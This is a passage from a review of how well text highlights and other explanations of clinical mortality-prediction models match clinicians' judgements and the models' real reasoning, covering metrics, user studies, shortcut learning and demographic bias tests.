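Overlap is a common measure of plausibility. If $H$ is the set of tokens the clinician marked and $A$ is the set the software highlighted, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the clinician also marked. Recall is the share of the clinician's marks that the highlights cover. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

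Suppose the clinician marks "no melena" and the software highlights only "melena". Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, a good score for a highlight that leaves out the word that reverses the meaning. DeYoung and colleagues also use a stricter measure, intersection over union, which divides the number of tokens two passages share by the number that either one covers. A highlight counts as a match if the result is above 0.5. Here it is exactly 0.5, so "melena" fails. But "intubated" would get the same scores if the clinician had marked "remains intubated", even though the missing word hardly matters there, because both measures only count tokens.

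Overlap scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what chance and good agreement look like. The precision of random highlights equals, on average, the share of the note that the clinician marked, so if the clinician marked a tenth of the note, a precision of 0.10 is no better than chance. People also disagree about which passages to mark. In six of the collections that DeYoung and colleagues assembled, the average F1 between one person's marks and the reference marks ranged from 0.62, for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.87, for checking factual claims. Two doctors looking for signs of a coming death would probably agree less, because a note from the first two days in intensive care doesn't contain the outcome, whereas the text in those tasks contains the answer.

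*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, objects to treating a single human explanation as the standard when several could be valid. It also argues that evaluations of plausibility ignore the evaluators' expertise.

### A medical student and a model mark the same notes

*XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support* (Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues, 2024) tested highlights for mortality predictions for faithfulness and plausibility. Its models predicted death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a MIMIC-III stay, using measurements and either nursing notes or admission notes like van Aken's. The text model, a BERT model trained on clinical notes, had an AUROC of 0.80 with nursing notes and 0.74 with admission notes. Adding measurements raised the best AUROC to 0.83.

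The highlights came from two refinements of attention. One multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, so a token whose vector is close to zero no longer gets a high score. The other tracks how the layers mix information between tokens. To test faithfulness, the team masked the tokens with the highest scores and measured the AUROC again.

| Tokens masked in each note | Highest-scoring tokens | Random tokens |
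|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 |

The AUROC was 0.80 before masking, and masking the top 15 tokens made the model rank about 66 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients in the wrong order. (The table's caption attributes these figures to the admission-note model, but the 0.80 matches the AUROC of the nursing-note model.) Masking 15 random tokens changed almost nothing, so blanks alone did not lower its performance. Masked notes are still unrealistic, but this is reasonable evidence that the model used the highlighted tokens.

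For the plausibility test, the team picked 200 patients whose predicted risk changed when the model used the notes as well as the measurements. The predicted risk rose for half and fell for the rest, and the team did not check whether the changes were right. A final-year medical student, whom the paper sometimes calls a physician, then marked the passages that pointed to death or survival.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
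|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes | 0.141 | 0.204 | 0.166 |
| Admission notes | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Nursing notes and measurements | 0.102 | 0.159 | 0.124 |
| Admission notes and measurements | 0.110 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

The highlights had passed a faithfulness test, but they failed a plausibility test. Even for the best model, the student had marked only about 14 of every 100 highlighted tokens, and the highlights missed about 80% of the student's marks.

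Some of the mismatch comes from different marking habits. The student marked a few long stretches of text and often marked a condition only once, even if the note repeated it. The model's highlights were scattered and covered repeated mentions. Each extra mention lowered precision, even though the student agreed that the condition mattered.

Other differences are harder to excuse: the student marked some measured values in the text, but the highlights never did, and they included the word "patient" and times of day. Ravichandran and colleagues suspect that the models are poor at distinguishing acute problems, such as active bleeding, from conditions the patient already had, such as diabetes. They also attribute some of the differences to negation, because the student marked "no melena" where the highlights had only "melena". But the model may still have used the "no", since "melena" gets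 its own Shapley value even in the three-word toy model, which handles negation correctly. The highlights also included some complete negations, such as "denies pain".

It is hard to say how bad an F1 of 0.166 is, because Ravichandran and colleagues compared masking, but not overlap, with a random baseline and had no second annotator. The student's marks also aren't a record of what predicts death. If the highlights are faithful, the low overlap shows that the model bases its estimate on different evidence than a medical student would use. Tuning the highlights to match the student's marks would hide that difference.

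When the team removed height and weight from the measurements model, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.78, although their medical expert confirmed that neither matters for this prediction. Staff had often not recorded them, and the software filled the gaps with default values of 170 cm and 81 kg. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that changes in weight might reflect fluid balance, but the model could also have learnt something from which patients had default values. The student's list matched the model fairly well on the other measurements. It included three of the five that most influenced the model's predictions, namely oxygen saturation, the total Glasgow Coma Scale score and its motor component.

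### One physician rates the sentences

Having clinicians rate the passages the software chose, instead of marking the note independently, avoids the problem of exact overlap. Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, designed a two-task protocol for this. Their model predicted death in intensive care from MIMIC-III notes with an AUROC of 0.78 and gave each sentence an attention weight. The software selected sentences with above-average weights, up to a tenth of the text and at most 20 sentences.

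In the labelling task, a physician read the selected sentences one at a time and decided after each whether to predict the outcome or ask for another. This resembles a sufficiency test with a human reader in place of the model. The physician made a prediction in almost all of the 255 cases and was right 82.7% of the time, usually after reading about four sentences, or roughly 0.5% of the note.

The physician was right about 96.3% of the survivors but only 69.2% of the patients who died. Feng and colleagues had used only cases that the model predicted correctly, so the physician missed almost a third of the deaths that the model had caught. The physician commented that a condition that looks bad can lead to opposite outcomes depending on the patient's other problems, which the selected sentences often left out. The team therefore suggest showing the full note with the sentences highlighted.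 They did not test the physician on the full note or on random sentences, so it's unclear how much the selection helped.

In the rating task, the physician saw the model's prediction and judged whether each selected sentence helped to explain it. The 1,444 sentences came from 128 new patients, and the model's predictions were again correct for all of them.

| | Patients who died | Survivors | Reported average |
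|---|---|---|---|
| All selected sentences rated helpful | 61.7% | 82.7% | 72.2% |
| First four sentences rated helpful | 75.9% | 86.4% | 80.0% |

The overall figure of 72.2% gives the two groups equal weight. Two-thirds of the sentences came from patients who died, so the share of all sentences that the physician found helpful was closer to 69%. The physician found the first four sentences helpful more often than the rest, which supports highlighting fewer sentences.

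These percentages depend heavily on what "helpful" means. For mortality, a sentence about multiple organ failure was helpful if the model had predicted death, and one about stable laboratory results was helpful if it had predicted survival. Irrelevant sentences were unhelpful. The study also covered sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and there an irrelevant sentence counted as helpful if the model had predicted no sepsis. The physician rated 95% of the sentences for those patients as helpful, but many of these sentences might have been rated unhelpful under the mortality definition.

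A sentence counted as helpful if it fitted the prediction medically, whether or not the model had used it. The physician who rated the sentences had also helped write the definitions, and without a second rater it is unclear how much of the result was personal judgement.

Clinicians' time is expensive, so some researchers have tried to evaluate highlights without collecting new judgements. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) used a clinician's earlier judgements of 14-token snippets from discharge summaries to train a classifier that predicts whether the clinician would have found new snippets plausible. This makes it easy to compare many methods, but the classifier can only predict one person's opinions of text that person never saw.

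### Highlights against written explanations

Hou and Wang's 2025 survey is the most direct evidence on which explanations clinicians prefer from a mortality model that reads notes. Its 32 participants, mostly nurses, compared four ways of explaining predictions from admission notes: words highlighted by LIME, passages highlighted by attention, similar past patients, and free-text rationales written by GPT-4. Fifteen participants ranked the rationales first, 12 chose LIME, and none chose attention.

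The gap between rationales and LIME could easily be due to chance. If those 27 people had each tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time. The result for attention is much clearer, but it doesn't show that highlighting itself is unpopular, since LIME also highlights words in the note. Attention may have done worse because its weights don't show whether a word raised or lowered the risk.

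In comments that partly explain their choices, participants said that written rationales could help staff communicate with patients, and they valued similar patients as evidence that could build trust in the system. Hou and Wang also recommend designing for different levels of expertise, with quick general tools for some clinicians and more specialised ones for others.

A separate model made the predictions that GPT-4 explained, so a rationale could be fluent and medically sensible without describing anything that model had done. A reader of the survey's examples could not have noticed this. Hou and Wang also screened out examples with obvious errors, which probably made the explanations look better than they would on a ward. They asked for opinions but did not measure decisions.

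The *EviGen* study found a similar preference for prose. Li and colleagues showed their seven students explanations for 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, each with a prediction of death within a year of leaving hospital. The students preferred the format from the team's own system, which combined quoted passages and their attribution scores with a sentence or two of reasoning about each passage. They liked it more than a plain written explanation or a list of the passages with their scores.

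| | Quotes with reasoning | Written explanation | Passages and scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.34 | 2.71 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.12 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| Sufficient detail (1–5) | 3.29 | 2.00 | 3.43 |
| Standard usability score (0–100) | 70.0 | 83.6 | 30.7 |

The bare list is the closest to a highlight. The students found it very hard to use but gave it the best rating for detail, and they trusted it only slightly less. Unlike a highlight, the list leaves out the surrounding note, so its poor usability score may not apply to highlights.

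The students could not see the patients' records, so they had to assume that the predictions were right and the quotations were real. In the team's automated checks, only 56% to 73% of the system's mortality explanations had every quotation and citation correct, depending on the language model that wrote them. Li and colleagues call the study a pilot and are preparing a larger one with licensed clinicians.

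### Explanations of measurements

Two other studies from 2026 asked clinicians about models that use measurements instead of notes. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American health systems. The model they asked about used 55 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to predict whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

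Each participant saw three types of explanation for the same five cases. One gave attribution scores from integrated gradients. Another was a counterfactual, which showed which features would have to change for the patient to leave the top 5% of predicted risk. The last was a rule, which listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient there. Participants rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also ranked the five features they considered most important and could change the ranking after each explanation.

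| | Attribution scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the predictions" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking, per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrased.) Attribution scores did best on every row, but all the average agreement ratings were between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type as a whole at the end, the differences in trust were no longer statistically significant. Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important features, which again favours marking less.

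Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because nurses' work follows set protocols more closely, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do. If so, a survey of mostly nurses, like Hou and Wang's, may not predict what physicians want.

The changes in ranking are the study's closest measure of behaviour. They show that explanations influenced what clinicians considered important, but there was no correct ranking to compare them with, so it is unclear whether the changes were improvements. The participants' data table also contained only the 13 features that appeared in at least one explanation, so their first rankings were already closer to the model's than they would have been with all 55 features.

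All five cases came from patients in the top 5% of predicted risk. The team altered some values to raise the risk further, and a clinician confirmed that the cases looked high-risk. Participants therefore had no obvious false alarm to reject. Brown and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong, and that self-reported trust may not match objective measures.

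Interviews can show why clinicians trust an explanation. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. In two scenarios, the researchers showed them the top three factors behind an alert according to two explanation methods that disagreed. In the first, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and the other method did not list that sign.

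Conflicting explanations did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. They would examine the patient anyway, and several pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six said that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. But the scenarios included only correct predictions, and on a ward nobody knows whether an alert is correct when it appears. Clinicians might react differently to conflicting explanations of an alert that could be wrong.

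Twelve of the 14 participants linked their trust to how well the tool matched their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred a method because it "fits with my ground truth". This is plausibility in the strict sense, and a clinician who relies on it cannot recognise a highlight that matches their own reasoning but not the model's. It could also make them discount a faithful highlight on something they had overlooked, though a few participants said that an unexpected but plausible explanation would make them reconsider.

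Some of their requests apply to highlighting. Nine wanted information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history and other illnesses, much of which is in the notes. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. They thought junior staff would benefit most, and that explanations would matter less once people had seen the tool perform well for a while.

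### More trust is not better judgement

Suppose a model raises 100 alarms and 30 of those patients die, which is about the rate for ISeeU2. Suppose also that staff act on 60% of alarms without highlights and 80% with them, whether the alarm is true or false. With highlights, they would respond to 6 more true alarms and 14 more false ones. A survey would show that highlights had increased trust, but staff would be no better at telling true alarms from false ones.

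If the highlights helped staff recognise false alarms, so that they acted on 80% of the true alarms and only 40% of the false ones, they would act on 52 alarms overall instead of 60. Their judgement would be much better, but they might well report less trust in the model when surveyed. Average trust can therefore fall while trust calibration improves.

Measuring calibration requires showing clinicians wrong predictions, which these studies mostly did not do. Feng and colleagues used only correct predictions, as did Rahman and colleagues, and Li and colleagues had their students assume that every prediction was correct. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, describes studies whose authors warn that explanations can cause too much trust as well as too little. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of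 artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, but that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

People also don't always know whether an explanation has influenced them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, found no correlation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

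*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar split outside clinical care. Participants welcomed the software's explanations, but these did not significantly change how much of its advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. If clinicians respond to highlights the same way, they might read the coloured words and check less of the note.

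## How a convincing highlight can mislead

A highlight can look right to a clinician and still mislead in three ways. In the simplest case, it marks words that had little effect on the model's estimate. Suppose the phrase "family meeting" produced most of a high risk estimate, but the software highlights "septic shock". The doctor sees a good medical reason and has little cause to question the estimate. A masking test could catch this, because hiding "septic shock" would hardly change the estimate.

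A highlight can also correctly identify a phrase that the model should not have relied on. If the software colours "family meeting" and the phrase did raise the estimate, the highlight passes the masking test. But families also meet staff to choose a rehabilitation clinic, which does not suggest that the patient is likely to die soon. To catch this, a developer can add the phrase to the notes of patients who are doing well, see whether their predicted risk rises, and ask a clinician whether it should.

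The hardest mistake to notice is when a highlight marks a word that does affect the estimate, but the reader misunderstands why. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and doctors test for it when they suspect a heart attack. A reader who sees "troponin" highlighted will probably assume that a high result raised the estimate, but the model may have learnt only that patients who get the test die more often. Masking the word can't distinguish these explanations, because it lowers the estimate in both cases, but editing the test result can. As an invented example, suppose the estimate is 30% with a normal troponin, 31% with a very high one and 22% when the note doesn't mention the test. The estimate then depends on whether the doctor ordered the test and hardly at all on the result.

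CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub, warns that readers may mistake what caused a prediction for what causes the illness.

### Traces of care

Notes record what staff did as well as how the patient was. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model can predict from the staff's actions without any measurements. It used billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 hospitals, which list tests, drugs and rooms but no results. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, using the first day's charges and basic facts about the patient and the admission. A published model that had the full records, including notes and laboratory results, reached 0.95.

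The comparison is loose, because the full-record model came from only two hospitals and much of the 0.89 came from the basic facts. Still, the billing model did this well without any blood pressure or laboratory values. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suspect that many clinical models are "looking over clinician's shoulders", and they ask developers to beat the billing model before claiming a model can guide decisions. They also cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours. Clinicians usually order a test in the middle of the night because they are worried about the patient.

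End-of-life phrases are a much stronger signal. *Natural language word embeddings as a glimpse into healthcare language* examined a year of inpatient records from teaching hospitals and found a seven-day death rate of 56.7% for the phrase "withdrawal of care" and 57.6% for "un-survivable". Any model trained to predict death will learn to use such phrases.

A model's reliance on words about end-of-life care can be a fault, depending on what the prediction is for. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Mortality Prediction* describes a model meant to select patients with dementia for earlier palliative care. Its top-ranked group of words for predicting death within two years included "hospice", "comfort", "DNR" and "morphine". Patients with these words in their notes have often had the palliative care conversation already, so identifying them is least useful. Other highly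 ranked groups, on mental state and delirium, could be more useful for selecting patients for earlier care.

Developers can limit this shortcut by controlling which notes and patients they use. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) warns that comfort care orders and the withdrawal of treatment can reveal the outcome, and treats the first 48 hours in intensive care as the safe window for testing. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) repeats its evaluation after excluding patients receiving only comfort measures. Neither remedy is complete, because staff can decide on comfort care within the first 48 hours, and excluding patients with a formal comfort care order leaves in those whose families were still discussing one.

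Writing habits can become shortcuts too. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) found one in a model that sorts chest X-ray reports into those with and without a finding. Radiologists name any disease they find, but otherwise they often write that the "chest examination" showed no problem, so the model learnt to connect that phrase with healthy patients. When a test sentence stated that the chest examination had found signs of disease, the model still classified it as "no finding". Adding "chest examination" to every report raised the share of normal reports that the model recognised by 2.1% and lowered the share of abnormal ones by 2.2%. The changes were small, but a highlight on "chest examination" would look sensible to a doctor. Some habits don't involve a particular word that could be highlighted, such as the note length that Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez detected only through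 the padding.

### A colleague's pessimism as evidence

Nurses and doctors also write down what they expect to happen, often without meaning to. Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality*, measured the tone of nursing notes for 27,477 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, 11% of whom died within 30 days of admission. They used a general-purpose program that scores adjectives and adverbs from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) using a word list, then averages the scores.

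One sample note describes a family who were "aware of grim condition" and had asked for comfort measures only. It scored −0.25, the average of "grim" (−1), "aware" (+0.25) and "only" (0). The method is crude enough that a note about a 25-year-old man with seven gunshot wounds scored +0.1, because the program scores "old" as slightly positive.

Even this crude score predicted death. After adjustment for gender, type of unit and severity of illness (SAPS-II score), each 0.1 rise in a patient's average tone went with 54% lower odds of dying within 30 days. That would lower an 11% risk to about 5%. But survivors' notes averaged only 0.03 higher than those of patients who died. Adding tone raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.819, or about 10 more correctly ranked pairs in every 1,000.

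Some of that gain may come from later information. The tone came from notes written throughout the hospital stay, except for the last 12 hours before a death, while SAPS-II normally uses data from the first day in intensive care. But Waudby-Smith and colleagues think tone also captures the nurses' intuition and experience, and they cite earlier studies in which clinicians predicted death reasonably well.

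If they are right, the notes contain forecasts as well as facts, and a model that reads them can hand a colleague's forecast back to the doctor as a finding of its own. The damage comes from counting the same opinion twice. In Bayesian terms, new evidence multiplies the odds of death by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence appears in patients who die than in patients who survive:

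$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of death at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and then reads a nurse's note that calls the outlook "grim". If that word is three times as common in notes about patients who die as in notes about those who survive, the odds rise to 0.75 and the risk to 43%. The doctor then opens the risk display, which also gives a high estimate and highlights "grim". If the doctor treats this as a second opinion and multiplies the odds by three again, the risk rises to 69%, although the doctor has learnt nothing new about the patient.

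The highlight could prevent this mistake, because a doctor who notices that the coloured word is the one already in the nurse's note can discount the estimate. The mistake is easier to make when the highlight falls on "family meeting" or a morphine order, which look like facts about the case but reflect the same opinion. If staff stop treatment partly because the estimate was high, they could also make the forecast come true. The patient's death would then appear to confirm the estimate, and the next model would train on that record.

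The nurse's opinion can still be useful. A doctor who has just come on duty might want to know that the night staff were worried, and an audit that compares hospitals doesn't need independent evidence about each patient. For a decision about one patient, a developer could mask words about opinions and care planning, then show the estimate with and without them. Masking would miss opinions that staff expressed through the tests they ordered, but it would show how much the estimate depends on the opinions and plans they wrote down.

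### Changing how a note describes the patient

Behavioural testing is a way to look for bad reasons behind a model's predictions without using highlights. A tester changes the input in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes as it should, without looking inside the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought this idea from software engineering to language models and found serious errors, such as in handling negation, in models that scored as well as people on standard benchmarks.

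Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, tested three models that predict mortality from admission notes. They rewrote each of 9,829 test notes several times, changing only the patient's stated gender, age or ethnicity, and averaged the predicted risk of death over all the notes for each version. The models had the same architecture and training on this task, and differed only in the texts they were pretrained on.

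| Stated in every note | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |
| No ethnicity | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| White | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
| African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
| Hispanic | 33.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 33.0% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

All three models gave transgender patients the lowest risk of the three gender groups. The training data contained only seven mentions of such patients, most of whom were probably young, so the models may have learnt to associate the word "transgender" with the lower risk of young patients. They could then underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient. The average shifts in predicted risk are small, at most 1.6 percentage points, but the shifts for individual patients can be much larger.

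Leaving out ethnicity gave the highest risk in every model. No highlight could reveal this, because a missing word can't be coloured.

The models differed more clearly in how they responded to age. The predictions of CORe, which van Aken's group had built earlier, again followed the peaks in the training data. PubMedBERT's predictions rose a little after 60 and more steeply after 90, while BioBERT's hardly changed until the note gave an age over 90. A highlight on "84-year-old" would look equally plausible in all three models, but it would probably misrepresent BioBERT's prediction. The models' AUROCs, between 0.826 and 0.843, don't reflect these differences. Van Aken and colleagues warn that the most accurate model, PubMedBERT, was especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity. That fits its diagnosis predictions, but for mortality the table shows larger shifts in CORe.

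*Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect in another model trained on MIMIC-III notes. In one test, stating that the patient was black lowered the predicted risk of death by about 16%, while stating that the patient was Caucasian barely changed it. An estimate that is too low is dangerous in triage because staff may attend to someone else first. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers deleted stigmatising words such as "abuser" and "noncompliant". Deleting these words from the training notes also cut the difference in F1 score between black and white patients from 2.97% to 0.05% when the model read the first 24 hours of notes.

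A highlight on "noncompliant" would probably convince most doctors, since patients who miss treatment get sicker. But the word also reflects the writer's judgement, and earlier research found such language more often in the notes of black patients. The deleted words also include "compliant", "adherent" and "narcotics", which can be ordinary clinical information, so removing stigma may not explain all of the improvement.

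Behavioural tests only cover characteristics that someone has thought to test. Tests for gender, age and ethnicity, for example, won't reveal a shortcut based on a ward's standard phrases. Highlights could in principle suggest what to test next, if they reliably mark shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

### Planting a shortcut to see if highlights find it

To check this, researchers can teach a model a shortcut on purpose. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with film reviews and online comments. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the original texts, inserted them into copies of some texts and labelled those copies according to the tokens. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, a token affected the label only if a second one was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two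 tokens.

The models scored almost 100% on new texts with planted tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The first group therefore relied on the planted tokens, and a faithful method should rank those tokens first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that reached the top of the ranking, for a BERT model and film reviews of about 200 tokens. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each review, and integrated gradients used BERT's mask token as the baseline.

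| Method | One token | Two tokens together | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The two-token results matter most for clinical notes, because "family" and "meeting" mean little on their own. The simplest method, the length of the gradient, performed best, but its scores are unsigned, so a display can't use them to choose between red and blue. It also did badly on an older type of network, the LSTM, where it usually found only one of the two tokens. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another. Small choices within a method also matter. With a different baseline, integrated gradients found the single token in only 28% of cases.

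Real shortcuts are probably harder to find than planted ones. The planted tokens always determined the label, whereas a phrase such as "family meeting" only shifts the probability. Bastings and colleagues also knew which tokens to look for. A developer who doesn't know might see a shortcut highlighted and not recognize it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heatmaps can reveal spurious correlations in image models. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. When the researchers knew what to look for, the heatmaps usually marked the tag and the stripes, but all the methods did poorly at marking the blur. The heatmaps also tended to mark the tag in models that didn't rely on it, so a developer who trusted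 them could reject a sound model.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for a model that relied on a planted shortcut.

| Participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
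| Heatmap (a smoothed gradient) | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. The explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt without showing people what was wrong. The only participants who rejected the model had been warned and saw scores for named concepts that included the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a developer should first suspect a particular shortcut and then inspect explanations of inputs that contain it. For a mortality model, that would mean collecting notes that contain "family meeting" and checking how the software colours the phrase.

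Later results are a little more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may reveal them. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and traced how a large language model used them. Early layers built up information about the name, which certain attention heads in later layers then used to change the prediction. A new method that scores words through these heads separated shortcuts from other words better than the standard methods it was compared with. The method requires access to the model's internals, and a clinical shortcut spread over many phrases may not pass through so few heads.

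### Can a highlight justify a decision about one patient?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that explanations can help people study a model in general but can't support decisions about individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) set out this argument and reply to it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

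The argument assumes that explanations can be inaccurate or deceptive. The planted-shortcut experiments support this for text, since some popular methods missed half of the tokens that decided the answer. Cinà and colleagues agree but reply that every technology can fail, and that people can work around failures they know about. They also recommend simple models where possible, and the assumption hardly applies to simple models whose word effects are known exactly.

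The next premise is that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them. Cinà and colleagues think this applies mainly to images. If a heatmap marks a kidney, users can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place, because a pixel has no meaning on its own. Entries in a health record, such as body mass index and glucose, have clear meanings, so a clinician can judge whether they are sensible reasons for the prediction.

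Every clinician knows what "troponin" means, but highlighting the word in a note doesn't show whether the test result, the order for the test or the surrounding sentence changed the mortality estimate. Highlighting therefore explains a prediction much better when the input is a table of measurements than when it is a note.

Users who can't judge an explanation fall back on intuition, which gives them no good grounds for accepting it. People also more readily believe explanations that agree with what they already think. Cinà and colleagues reply that researchers often misuse p-values too, yet nobody concludes that science should abandon significance tests, and they recommend better training for users. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since researchers are trained in statistics and many still misuse p-values. Researchers have used deliberately biased models to try to find out whether clinicians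 notice when a highlight shows a bad reason for a prediction.

If all the premises hold, a doctor can't defend a decision by pointing to a sensible-looking highlight. Babic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They call the false impression of knowing how the model works "ersatz understanding". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still finds that explanations are unstable, only partly faithful and poorly validated in clinics.

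A simplified explanation can still be genuine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a comparison with the ideal gas law, which leaves out most of what real gas molecules do and still helps people understand gases. But physicists know fairly well when the gas law fails, and a doctor reading one highlighted note has no similar way to tell when the highlighting does.

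The stronger replies concern uses of highlights other than justifying decisions. Developers can use them to find faults, such as the padding in ISeeU2, and drop a model before it reaches a trial. This use is consistent with the original argument, in which explanations can still help at the level of the whole model. Cinà and colleagues add that clinicians who question individual explanations can report problems that developers missed. They argue that hospitals need not choose between explanations and rigorous trials, and want both.

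Highlights can also help readers check facts, as with the "cardiac arrest" that was really the father's. A false or irrelevant fact is a reason to doubt an estimate that depends on it, but a true one doesn't show that the model weighed it correctly or that the rest of the note supports the estimate. A highlight doesn't guarantee that the estimate depends on the highlighted sentence, but the doctor could test this by removing the sentence and running the model again.

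Ethicists are divided over whether hospitals should require explanations at all. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 publications on decision support systems and found that 27 argued against a general ethical requirement for explainability and 17 argued for one.

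## Whether explanations help clinicians judge when to rely on a prediction

Whether explanations are worth requiring depends partly on what clinicians do after reading them. Researchers can test this by showing people some predictions with an explanation and some without, then counting how often they follow correct and incorrect predictions. Researchers need to look at both counts, because an explanation can make decisions more accurate overall while making people worse at spotting the model's mistakes.

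### Following right and wrong advice

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Without highlights, clinicians follow 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With highlights, they follow 85% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. Rejecting advice means giving the opposite answer, so clinicians are also right whenever they reject wrong advice:

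$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1 - p)(1 - w)$$

Here $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $a$ is the share of right advice that clinicians follow, and $w$ is the share of wrong advice that they follow. All the rates are invented.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong advice followed | 40% | 70% |
| Difference | 30 points | 15 points |
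| Accuracy if the model is right in 80 of 100 cases | 68% | 74% |
| Accuracy if the model is right in 50 of 100 cases | 65% | 57.5% |

When the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, the highlights lead clinicians to follow its advice in 12 more cases where it is right and 6 more where it is wrong, so their accuracy rises by 6 points. But their discrimination, the difference between how often they follow right and wrong advice, halves. The highlights have only moved clinicians closer to following the model every time, which would make them right in 80 cases.

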